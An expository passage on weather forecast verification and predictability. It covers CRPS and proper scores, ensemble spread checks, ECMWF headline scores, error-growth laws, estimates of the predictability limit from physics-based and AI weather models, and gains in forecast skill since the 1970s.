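Subtracting the distance between members doesn't favour a vague forecast, because spreading the members out also moves them away from the outcome. If the members forecast temperatures of −6, 3 and 12 and the outcome is 4, their average distance from the outcome is 6.33. Subtracting 4 for the distance between members gives a CRPS of 2.33.

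The CRPS can also be written as an integral:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than z, and H(z) is 0 if z is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. At each z, the squared difference between F and H is the Brier score for the event "no higher than z", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. In the rain example, F is ⅓ between 1 and 3 mm and ⅔ between 3 and 5 mm. The integral is 2 × (⅓)² + 1 × (⅔)² + 1 × (⅓)² = 0.78, as before.

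The number of members affects the score. With the formula above, the average CRPS of a reliable ensemble of M members is (1 + 1/M) times that of an unlimited one, which makes it 2% higher for 50 members and 1% higher for 100. Dividing the sum of the distances between members by M(M − 1) instead of M² removes this effect. Zamo (2018) compared several such formulas and recommended different ones for different types of ensemble.

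### Skill against the climatological distribution

The CRPS skill score (CRPSS) compares a forecast with the climatological distribution for the place and date:

CRPSS = 1 − CRPS / CRPS of climatology

This reference is harder to beat than the long-term average used in the previous section, because it includes the probabilities of all the usual outcomes. If the weather variable follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, the climatological distribution has an average CRPS of 0.56s. A single forecast with anomalies of realistic size has an average absolute error of 1.13s × √(1 − AC). A single forecast therefore needs an AC above 0.75 to beat the climatological distribution on CRPS, but only above 0.5 to beat the long-term average on root-mean-square error.

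ECMWF's control forecast reaches an AC of 0.6 at day 8 or 9, so it probably passes 0.75 at around day 7. Beyond that, by this measure, someone who takes the single forecast at face value would do better with a table of past weather for the date. When the single forecast no longer correlates with the outcome, its CRPSS is −100%. A reliable ensemble spreads out as it loses information, so its skill approaches zero but never falls below it.

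For an ideal ensemble of normally distributed forecasts, CRPSS = 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the ensemble mean and the outcome, both measured as departures from the climatological average. A skill of 25% requires a correlation of 0.66, and a skill of 10% requires 0.44.

At long lead times, skill is so low that small differences in CRPS matter a great deal. If the skill is 10% and the CRPS rises by 2%, the skill falls to 8.2%, a loss of almost a fifth. Having 50 ensemble members instead of an unlimited number also raises the CRPS by 2%, so a comparison at day 10 can depend on which version of the formula a centre uses.

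### Why misreporting does not pay

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% might be tempted to say 100%, to sound confident, or 50%, to avoid blame. Under the Brier score, both lead to a worse expected result. If q is the chance the forecaster believes in and p the one they report, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, compared with 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

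Other plausible scores lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, where lower is better, an honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 and an exaggerated 100% would have 0.30. Statisticians call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The CRPS is also strictly proper. Proper scores therefore encourage what Murphy called consistency.

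Whether scoring rewards honest forecasts depends on which cases go into the average. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the normal practice of ranking methods by their mean score over all cases in a test set. If a newspaper scored only the days when a storm struck, a forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting a storm every day.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that when all the forecasts being compared are imperfect, their ranking generally depends on which proper score is used. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) explains that, for yes-or-no events, each proper score is a different weighted average over users with different costs and losses.

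If a model is always too warm and developers can adjust only its spread, the ensemble with the best CRPS will be too wide, because the extra width covers some of the bias. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, warn that users who then subtract the bias will be left with too much spread. They recommend also checking the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts.

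One method splits a change in CRPS into contributions from bias, the error of the ensemble mean and the spread. In one upgrade of the IFS, the CRPS of five-day temperature forecasts high above the tropics got worse by several per cent. A shift in bias of less than 0.1 °C caused 86% of that change. Temperatures there vary so little that a shift of that size matters to the score, though hardly anyone would notice it.

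### Does the spread match the error?

In a reliable ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member. The average squared distance between the outcome and the ensemble mean should therefore match the average variance of the members, after a small correction for the number of members (4% of the variance for 50 members). If the spread is smaller than the error, the ensemble is overconfident.

Haiden and colleagues found that the spread of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of 500 hPa height matched the forecast error very well in the winter of 2024–25. For temperature at 850 hPa, the spread was too small, and the shortfall was larger than in previous winters.

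An ensemble's spread should match the typical error in each kind of weather, not just on average. Suppose the typical error is 2 °C in quiet weather and 6 °C in stormy weather, and the two are equally common. An ensemble with a spread of 4.5 °C every day would match the average error but wouldn't show which days were uncertain. Centres check for this with a spread-reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts by spread into groups of equal size and plot each group's average error against its spread. For a good ensemble, the points lie near the diagonal. Haiden and colleagues report that global ensembles captured the variations in uncertainty only moderately well on day 1 but generally well by day 6.

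Leutbecher points out that even a perfect ensemble cannot predict the size of each error. The outcome can fall close to the ensemble mean even when the spread is wide.

Another check is to record where the outcome falls among the ranked ensemble members. With 50 members, the outcome should fall in each of the 51 possible positions equally often, so it should lie outside the whole ensemble about 4% of the time. If it lies outside much more often, the ensemble is too narrow or biased.

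None of these checks measures skill. An ensemble of random past years would pass them all, and real ensembles increasingly resemble it at long lead times. Improving the spread can still improve the CRPS. The November 2024 upgrade of the IFS lowered the CRPS of winter wind forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 6% at day 10, and Haiden and colleagues list a wider spread near the ground as one of the main causes. It also led some members to predict rather extreme winds, so ECMWF is likely to reduce the spread again. At least part of that 6% came from representing the uncertainty better, which is useful but does not by itself improve predictions of which days will be windy.

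### Rare events and the ROC curve

For severe weather, centres often measure whether high probabilities tend to come before the event. They choose a threshold, such as 20% of ensemble members predicting a gale, and treat every forecast above it as a warning. The hit rate is the share of gales that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of days without a gale that had one. Repeating this for every threshold and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

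The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen day with a gale had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen day without one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if the forecasts separate the two kinds of day perfectly and 0.5 if they don't separate them at all. In ECMWF's example for unusually cold weather in Europe, the area falls from 0.859 for days 5–11 to 0.593 for days 19–32.

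The ROC area depends only on the order of the probabilities. In the rain example, the careful and overconfident forecasters both have an area of 0.74, although on the Brier score the careful one beats climatology and the overconfident one does much worse. Doubling all of an ensemble's small gale probabilities would not change its ROC area. The area therefore suits users who can correct the probabilities, but it can overstate the value of the forecasts to anyone who takes them literally.

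It can also hide how many warnings are false. Suppose gales occur on 50 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster warns of 40 of them but also issues 95 false warnings. The hit rate is 80%, and the false alarm rate is only 10% because 950 days have no gales, yet 70% of the warnings are false. For tropical cyclones, Haiden and colleagues also plot a modified curve that uses the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false.

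### ECMWF's headline scores

ECMWF monitors its progress with a small set of headline scores. Several of them are the lead times at which average skill falls to a fixed threshold.

| Forecast | Headline score |
|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, single forecast | Lead time at which the AC falls to 80% |
| 850 hPa temperature, ensemble | Lead time at which the CRPSS falls to 25% |
| 24-hour rain, single forecast | Lead time at which skill in telling dry, light and heavy apart falls to 45% (3–4 days) |
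| 24-hour rain, ensemble | Lead time at which the CRPSS falls to 10% (about 7 days) |
| Temperature at 2 m, ensemble | Share of forecasts with a CRPS above 5 K at day 5 |
| Extreme wind, ensemble | Skill based on ROC area at day 4 |
| Tropical cyclones, single forecast | Average position error at day 3 |
| Weekly temperature, ensemble | Skill in predicting the cold, middle or warm third of the climate in week 3 |

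A lead time is easier to understand than a skill score, but it depends on the threshold. ECMWF chose 10% for rain so that the score would describe forecasts about a week ahead. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2022) plots the temperature score for thresholds of both 25% and 50%. The score also doesn't reflect changes in skill beyond the crossing point, so a model could become much better at predicting rain on day 10 without changing the lead time at which its skill falls to 10%.

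Another drawback of the score for 500 hPa height is that it leaves out the ensemble. Haiden and colleagues saw no clear recent improvement in that score, partly because of year-to-year variations and partly because single forecasts had improved somewhat less than the ensemble.

For rain, whether an upgrade appears to help can depend on the score used. Haiden and colleagues compared the CRPSS, for forecasts about seven days ahead, with the diagonal skill score, which gives more weight to telling wet days from dry ones and less to reliability. The diagonal score showed a recent improvement, while the CRPSS was noisier and did not. When the total advantage over climatology is only 10%, an unchanged CRPSS is weak evidence that nothing improved.

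The score for extreme wind counts any wind above the 95th percentile of a station's climate, which occurs on about one day in 20. That gives ECMWF enough cases to measure, but most of them are far milder than the storms that cause serious damage. The score also covers only day 4 forecasts, so it doesn't directly measure the quality of warnings a week ahead.

ECMWF added the count of large temperature errors as a measure closer to users' concerns. A single forecast would count as a large error if it missed by more than 5 °C. If an ensemble had a normal distribution and a spread of 3 °C, its mean would have to miss by about 6.7 °C, because the ensemble had already indicated some uncertainty. *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores* (Haiden, Richardson and colleagues) reports that many of these errors occur when cold air settles near the ground, where small mistakes in low cloud, wind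 or snow cover greatly affect temperature. A 1% fall in average CRPS could come from slightly better forecasts on ordinary days, but the count of large errors changes only if the worst forecasts do. After the November 2024 upgrade, the number of large temperature and wind errors in the northern extratropics fell by about 10%, while rain forecasts improved by only 0.5–1% (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*).

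The 5 °C limit would work less well at longer lead times. In the part of Siberia where Haiden examined forecasts, temperatures vary around the climatological average with a standard deviation of about 7 °C. If they follow a normal distribution, even a perfectly reliable climatology forecast would count as a large error about a quarter of the time. As forecasts approach climatology, the count depends more on how variable the local weather is than on the forecasting system.

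Most of these scores also treat each day separately, whereas many people who use long forecasts care about what happens over several days. ECMWF's guide for hydrologists gives an artificial ten-day river forecast as an example. Its 11 members agreed on the total flow but put the peak on different days. The guide then rearranged the same daily values, joining the highest value from each day into one new member, the second highest into another, and so on. This left the CRPS for each day unchanged, but the CRPS for the ten-day total rose from 127 to 438 m³/s because the new members ranged from very wet to very dry.

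The same limitation affects how some AI weather models learn. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 15-day ensemble model to minimise the CRPS separately for each variable, place and time. Good daily scores from such a model are evidence only about each day's distribution, so someone planning for a week of flooding would also need scores for the weekly total.

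## How errors grow and how far ahead the weather can be predicted

How much further ECMWF can extend the lead times in its headline scores depends on how quickly forecast errors grow. The average error starts small, because the analysis is good, and grows by a roughly constant percentage per day for the first few days. Growth then slows and finally stops at saturation, the level at which the forecast is no closer to the outcome than the weather on a random day from the same season.

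### A law for the error curve

In 1982 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, described this curve with the same equation that biologists use for a population with limited food. If E is the root-mean-square error and E_sat is its saturation level,

dE/dt = a × E × (1 − E/E_sat)

While E is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the error grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/a days. As E approaches E_sat, the bracket shrinks to zero. From a starting error of E₀, the error after t days is

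E(t) = E_sat / [1 + (E_sat/E₀ − 1) × e^(−at)]

The table applies this to forecasts of 500 hPa height, using realistic values for the saturation level (140 m) and the doubling time (1.5 days).

| Lead time | Error from a 10 m start | Error from a 5 m start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 10 m | 5 m |
| 3 days | 33 m | 18 m |
| 6 days | 77 m | 52 m |
| 9 days | 116 m | 98 m |
| 12 days | 133 m | 127 m |
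| 15 days | 138 m | 136 m |

Halving the starting error means that a forecast takes a little over a day and a half longer to reach any given level of error. The resulting reduction in error shrinks from 45% at day 3 to 5% at day 12.

While errors are small, the proportional cut in starting error needed to gain a day of lead time depends only on the doubling time. If errors double every T days, the starting error must fall to 2^(−1/T) of its old value.

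| Doubling time | Cut needed for one more day | Cut needed for five more days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 97% |
| 1.5 days | 37% | 90% |
| 2 days | 29% | 82% |
| 2.5 days | 24% | 75% |

These figures assume that the model is perfect and that small errors double no faster than large ones.

### Comparing forecasts started a day apart

To measure the doubling time of small errors without mixing in the model's own faults, Lorenz compared forecasts that the same model made on successive days for the same date. For example, Monday's two-day forecast and Tuesday's one-day forecast both describe Wednesday. They differ only because Monday's forecast had already gone slightly wrong by Tuesday. Comparing such pairs at longer and longer lead times shows how quickly the model magnifies a small error.

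Lorenz compared ECMWF forecasts for the same time that were started a day apart, using the winter of 1980–81. He argued that if the model's weather diverges about as fast as real weather, forecast errors cannot fall below the differences between these forecasts unless the one-day forecasts improve. Simmons and Hollingsworth repeated the comparison for the following two decades and found that errors were much closer to this limit by 2001. In the eight winters up to then, the errors reached 60 m between half a day and one day sooner than the differences did. With a perfect model and the same one-day errors, forecasts would therefore have reached that error level at most about a day later.

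The floor is only as good as the model, however. ECMWF's model of the early 1980s produced weather that was too weak, so its forecasts diverged too slowly. As the model became more realistic, the measured doubling times got shorter, and forecasts beyond a few days improved less than the reduction in short-range error had promised. By the late 1990s the doubling times for the northern hemisphere, in days, looked like this:

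| Season | At day 1 | At day 2 | At day 3 | At day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1996–97 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| Winter 1998–99 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Winter 2000–01 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Summer 1997 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Summer 2001 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.42 |

Some of the variation comes from the weather. In the winter of 1998–99, a strong westerly flow ran from North America to the British Isles and amplified errors that had started further west. As a result, medium-range differences grew much faster than they did two winters later.

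Lorenz's equation has a single doubling time for small errors, which doesn't fit the winter of 2000–01. Simmons and Hollingsworth therefore turned to a version that Dalcher and Kalnay had used in 1987, with an added constant γ:

dE/dt = γ + a × E × (1 − E/E_sat)

Dalcher and Kalnay fitted their error-growth equation to the squared errors of actual forecasts. They interpreted γ as the error that an imperfect model adds every day, even when the forecast starts with no error. With γ included, small errors double every (ln 2)/(a + γ/E) days, so smaller errors double faster.

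Simmons and Hollingsworth needed γ even to fit the differences between two forecasts from the same model, where model error should mostly cancel, so γ could not simply be model error in their data. They suggested that recent upgrades had removed large-scale errors from the analysis more effectively than small-scale ones, which grow faster. Wind errors support this, because wind is more sensitive than height to small scales. Over four years, one-day errors in 500 hPa height fell by 32% in the northern hemisphere and 45% in the southern, but errors in wind at that level fell by only 11% and 27%.

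### Following forecasts to saturation

Ten-day forecasts end before their errors level off, or saturate. In November 2000 ECMWF began running one forecast a day out to 21 days, which let Simmons and Hollingsworth study the end of the error curve. In theory, errors saturate at √2 times the standard deviation of the weather within the season, which came to 144 m for the northern hemisphere that winter.

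The differences between successive forecasts stopped growing in the last two days. The forecast errors ended about 10 m higher because the model's average state had drifted, which added a systematic error of 55 m. The increase was much smaller than 55 m because the squares of the errors add, not the errors themselves. With the systematic error removed, both curves ended close to the theoretical level. After three weeks, a single forecast for a particular day therefore contained almost no information about that day's 500 hPa pattern.

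They also found that fitting only the first ten days gives too low a saturation level. For the southern hemisphere winter, a fit to ten days gave 144 m and a fit to all 21 days gave 170 m. ECMWF kept sea temperatures fixed in these runs, which may have reduced their skill near the end.

### The argument for a finite limit

Under Lorenz's 1982 equation, a better analysis always delays the saturation of errors, and every halving of the starting error delays it by the same amount. So even if errors saturate after three weeks, three weeks isn't necessarily the limit of prediction.

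In 1969 Lorenz found that in a simplified model of turbulence, errors at small scales spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest weather patterns became unpredictable after about two weeks, however small the initial errors were. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this fixed limit. In ordinary chaos, reducing the initial errors can always extend the forecast, though long forecasts require extremely small errors.

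The reasoning is easiest to follow as a sum. Suppose an error starts in features 100 km across, spreads to features 200 km across and then to features 400 km across, and each step takes about as long as an eddy of that size takes to turn over. If eddies of all sizes turned over equally fast, observing features half as large would always buy one more step of the same length. But if the energy of the wind falls with wavenumber k (the inverse of size) as k^(−5/3), an eddy half as large turns over in 63% of the time. When the last step takes time T, the whole journey from an infinitely small error takes

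T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7T

and no observing system can add anything to that.

If the energy falls as k^(−3), eddies of every size have the same turnover time, and the sum of those times has no limit. The atmosphere's spectrum follows this steep law for large weather systems and a shallower one, which gives a finite sum, below roughly 400 km. The case for a limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted therefore depends on scales that most global models represent poorly.

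Researchers have since used more detailed models to study the physics of error growth. In the account that Selz and Craig follow, tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain. Within 6 to 12 hours, two forecasts that began almost identically show clouds in different places. Gravity waves and the outflow from cloud tops then spread the errors over larger areas, where they grow with the large-scale flow until they reach the size of the planetary waves. Errors in today's forecasts skip the early stages because they start out large enough to grow directly at the scale of highs and lows. Selz and colleagues earlier estimated that the butterfly effect takes over once starting errors fall to about 10% of their present size.

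### Estimates from physics-based models

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim, whose own experiments are described below, trace it to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, which extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. That is more than three times as long as in the table above. They also cite recent criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model lacked friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms outside the tropics. The model may therefore be a poor way to calculate a limit, even if it illustrates one well.

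In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two of the most detailed global models then available, ECMWF's ensemble with a grid spacing of 9 km and a US model with a spacing of 3 km. They ran the US model in pairs of forecasts that began almost identically. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments. In *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), Zhang's team restated that with a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth of today's, forecasts might gain five days at best, which would extend midlatitude skill to about 15 days. The growth law also gives a five-day gain for a 90% cut in starting errors and a doubling time of 1.5 days, so the estimate doesn't depend on the butterfly effect, which matters for any gains beyond those five days.

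Selz and Craig looked beyond that point with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. They ran five-member ensembles for 45 days, starting from ten sizes of error between 100% and 0.1% of ECMWF's present uncertainty. Reducing the initial error to about 10% extended the predictable period by the expected amount at each step. Below 10%, further reductions added less time, and the limit settled at 12 to 13 days.

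Their threshold was fairly strict. They considered predictability lost when the spread in the winds about 9 km up reached a quarter of its saturation level, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between members. A correlation threshold of 0.6 would have given a later limit. All the runs also began on the same day, 26 June 2021, and ICON's most detailed version, with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, needed too much computing to run for more than a few days. Its short runs still showed the early stage clearly, with the energy of the differences growing about 100,000-fold in 12 hours from a starting error of 0.1%.

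### Starting states found with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports a much longer limit from a very different experiment. The experiment tested whether any starting state close to the analysis would have produced a good forecast weeks ahead. It used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, because the software can calculate how each number in the starting state affects the later error.

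They began with an ERA5 analysis, ran a two-day forecast and compared it with ERA5 for those two days. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, repeating this step up to 100 times before lengthening the forecast by three days and repeating the process. The final adjustments were about as large as the typical error of an analysis. Across 732 start times in 2020, the adjustments lowered the squared error at day 10 by an average of 86%, equivalent to a 63% cut in root-mean-square error. The smallest reduction in squared error was 77%. In a subset of 61 cases optimised over 32 days, the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

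No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, since finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim offer them as proof that some starting states lead to skilful forecasts of the real atmosphere after four weeks. They argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all skill within two weeks, no such states should exist.

Selz and Craig object that AI models are the wrong tool for this question. They gave tiny errors to six of them, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In some, small errors grew no faster than large ones, so predictability appeared to have no limit. Others showed fast early growth, but it was spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain, and in two models it was rounding noise that vanished when the researchers moved the calculation from a graphics processor to an ordinary one. Selz and Craig blame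 the training data, because analyses contain errors a thousand times larger than the ones they were testing, and a model can't learn from such data how such tiny errors behave.

Vonich and Hakim argue that the missing growth may not be a defect, because small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. They also point out that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, while the physics-based experiments compare a model with itself.

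In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested why AI models lack rapid error growth. They used another set of Lorenz's equations, in which 8 slow variables represent the large-scale flow and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. AI models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The same kind of network trained on the full data developed something like a butterfly effect, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The models trained without the fast variables had learned their average influence but not their rapid error growth.

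They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei that comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days and showed no fast growth of tiny errors. The version with one-hour steps did show fast growth and was skilful for only 2.0 days. This test is less conclusive because a forecast in one-hour steps passes through the network 24 times as often, which gives the network more chances to introduce errors. Still, both results suggest that tiny errors grow slowly in AI models because of what their training data left out, so this slow growth is poor evidence about how such errors grow in the atmosphere.

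The remaining estimate, 27.5 days, came from following real weather. It is uncertain because the search may have compensated for GraphCast's faults rather than corrected the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave their improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, the squared error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Adding the average of all their corrections to every starting state, which requires much less knowledge of the particular case, improved forecasts by only 1–2%.

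In November 2026 the same researchers cast more doubt on their result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 ten-day periods. This cut the error over the ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Changing just 1,536 parameters, about 0.004% of the model, cut the error at day 10 by 71%. They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. The error reduction from adjusting the starting state alone then fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast but rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather.

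The researchers now say these experiments make their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain. A flexible model can, it seems, reproduce weather that has already happened in several ways, so a close match doesn't show that the starting state was right. For now, estimates from physics-based models are the better guide. They put the limit for predicting daily weather outside the tropics at roughly two weeks, though this depends on how well the models represent storms and clouds.

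The disagreement matters less for current forecasts because starting errors are still about ten times larger than the level at which the butterfly effect would take over. Both sides therefore expect better analyses to keep improving forecasts. At the past rate of about a day per decade, gaining the five extra days that Zhang estimates are possible would take half a century.

### Scale, averaging and the skill horizon

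How far ahead the weather can be predicted depends on the size of the weather system. A thunderstorm's position may become unpredictable within hours, and that of a large high-pressure system only after a week or two. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments by Falko Judt and others that used models detailed enough to simulate individual storms. Errors in those experiments levelled off after 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

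How far ahead the weather can be predicted also depends on how much skill counts as enough. In 2015 Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher of ECMWF introduced the "forecast skill horizon", the lead time at which an ensemble stops being better than climatology. Vonich and Hakim report that Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of up to about 23 days. This is consistent with a limit of two weeks for a single forecast, because the ensemble only has to be measurably better than climatology, even if the difference is small. An ideal ensemble whose mean has a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome still has a CRPSS of 2%.

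| Estimate | What it compares | Criterion | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selz and Craig | Runs of one physics-based model with almost no starting error | Spread at 25% of saturation | 12–13 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Physics-based forecasts with a tenth of today's starting error | Midlatitude forecast skill | About 15 days |
| Judt and others | Nearly identical runs of storm-resolving models | Errors stop growing | 17 days in midlatitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
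| Buizza and Leutbecher | Ensemble forecasts and climatology | Any skill left | Up to about 23 days |
| Vonich and Hakim | AI forecasts fitted with hindsight and ERA5 | AC above 0.6 | 27.5 days |

Averaging over time extends the horizon further. Suppose 20% of the variance of daily temperature comes from something that changes slowly, such as warm water offshore, and 80% from passing weather systems. Three weeks ahead, a forecast that predicts the slow part perfectly and the weather systems not at all has a correlation of √0.2, or 0.45, with the temperature on a given day. Over a week, the effects of the passing systems partly cancel. If a week contains about three independent spells of weather, the variance they contribute to the weekly average is a third of what they contribute to a single day, and the forecast's correlation with that average is 0.65. The forecast is therefore more useful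 to someone who only needs to know whether the week will be warm, although it predicts individual days no better.

### Weeks two to six

Sub-seasonal forecasts depend on slow influences like these. One of the most important is the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of heavy rain and shifting winds that moves slowly eastwards around the tropics and affects weather elsewhere. Another is sudden stratospheric warming, a breakdown of the strong winds high above the winter pole that can affect surface weather for weeks.

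On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced that it had begun running an experimental AI model for this range. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the model is a version of its medium-range AI ensemble with a grid about four times coarser and 24-hour steps instead of six-hour ones, so that fewer errors build up by week 6. It also has extra levels in the stratosphere. Useful events at this range occur only a few times a year, so ECMWF kept the five years from 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing.

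AIFS-SUBS matches the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from week 2 to week 6 and has much smaller systematic errors. Its clearest advantage is in the tropics, where its forecasts of the rain-cloud part of the MJO stay skilful for about eight days longer. ECMWF also reports that 45 ensemble members predicted the stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026 17 days in advance, but one success is little evidence of how often such forecasts are right.

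A forecast that matches the physics-based ensemble still has only modest skill. In ECMWF's example of unusually cold weather in Europe, the ROC area for days 19 to 32 was not far above the no-skill value of 0.5. In the first published charts from AIFS-SUBS, the forecast starting from 29 November put most of Europe about 1 °C above normal for the week of Christmas. ECMWF describes this as a shift in the odds, and many places could still have a cold week.

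Other AI systems have reached about the same level with different methods. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. It forecasts the target period in a single step, with skill comparable to that of ECMWF's sub-seasonal system. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict a compressed description of the atmosphere that leaves out fine detail nobody can forecast weeks ahead. Overall, it is comparable to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and it does better on several measures in weeks 5 and 6.

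Systems this different may perform so similarly because they have already extracted most of the predictable signal. They may also share a weakness, since they all learn directly or indirectly from the same few decades of observations. Forecasts of the MJO, at least, still had room to improve. In *Subseasonal forecasting and MJO teleconnections in machine learning weather prediction models*, Peings, Dong and colleagues found that two AI models predicted the MJO as well as ECMWF did. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports that using AI to correct the output of three operational physics-based systems extended useful MJO forecasts by two to eight days.

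Most of these comparisons use past weather, which developers can consult many times while choosing between designs. Competitions that collect forecasts in advance avoid that problem. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) mentions two for this range, the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo and, more recently, ECMWF's AI Weather Quest.

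## What forecasts have gained since the 1970s

By the usual summary, weather forecasts have gained one day of lead time per decade. Bauer and colleagues based this rule on the anomaly correlation (AC) of 500 hPa height forecasts three, five, seven and ten days ahead, in a record that starts in 1981. It means a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The rule is an average over three decades for one variable. In some places and periods forecasts improved three times as fast, and for some kinds of weather they have barely improved.

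Brunet, Parsons and colleagues (2023) write in *Advancing Weather and Climate Forecasting for Our Changing World* that five-day forecasts outside the tropics are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were 40 years ago. This applies the rule of one day gained per decade, but Bauer and colleagues measured that rule only from day 3 onwards, and a rough check suggests that it fails at shorter lead times. ECMWF's single forecast now falls to an AC of 0.6 at about day 8.5. Working backwards from there with Lorenz's growth law and a doubling time of 1.5 days gives an AC of about 0.94 at day 5, and an error 36% as large as climatology's. In Hirano's table for the winter of 1987–88, the US model's error was 17% of climatology's after one day and 45% after three. By this estimate, a five-day forecast today is about as good as a two- to three-day forecast was then.

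Single forecasts near the limit of usefulness have also gained less than the rule of a day per decade implies. Hirano found that the US model's AC fell to 0.6 at 7.2 days in the winter of 1989–90. After 36 years of gains at that rate, it should now fall to 0.6 at nearly 11 days, but Mass (2026) puts the current US model at 8. The shortfall is large, though a comparison of one winter with one recent chart is weak evidence of a trend. The mean of the US ensemble, which is smoother than a single forecast, reaches 10 days and so makes up most of the shortfall.

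### The 1970s and 1980s

ECMWF issued its first forecasts in 1979, so the evidence for the 1970s comes mostly from the United States. *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* (Kalnay, Lord and McPherson, 1998) describes even two-day forecasts in the 1960s as "rather poor". The first US computer forecasts had been worse. *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018) describes how the weather services began in 1955 with a three-level model of the atmosphere that was of little use to forecasters, then tried a two-level model, which also failed, and then a single-level one. The single-level model did no better at first, but it was simple enough for them to find its faults, and by 1958 it was clearly improving forecasts of the 500 hPa height.

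Hirano tabulated the S1 score, which measures errors in the differences between neighbouring points, for US forecasts over North America. Lower scores are better.

| Year | S1, 500 hPa height | S1, sea-level pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 53.6 | 63.7 |
| 1960 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| 1970 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| 1980 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| 1990 | 22.0 | 37.2 |
| 1993 | 20.9 | 34.4 |

In the 1970s the score for the 500 hPa height (lower is better) fell by 25%, but the score for sea-level pressure fell by only 5%. In the 1980s both fell by 25%. The table understates the progress of the 1970s, because the switch from 30-hour manual forecasts to 36-hour computer forecasts came in 1975. Even so, people who wanted to know about the weather at the ground gained less in that decade than the upper-air scores suggest. Sea-level scores got worse between 1971 and 1974, rising from 51.2 to 55.1, and improved sharply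 only in 1978, when the National Meteorological Center gave its main model a finer grid.

Kalnay and her co-authors estimated that the skill of operational forecasts had at least doubled in the two decades before 1998. Hirano's skill scores, measured against the manual forecasts made up to 1966, are consistent with this. Between 1976 and 1993, skill rose from 25.5% to 55.9% for the 500 hPa height and from 13.1% to 45.7% for sea-level pressure. Skill for sea-level pressure more than tripled, mainly because it started so low.

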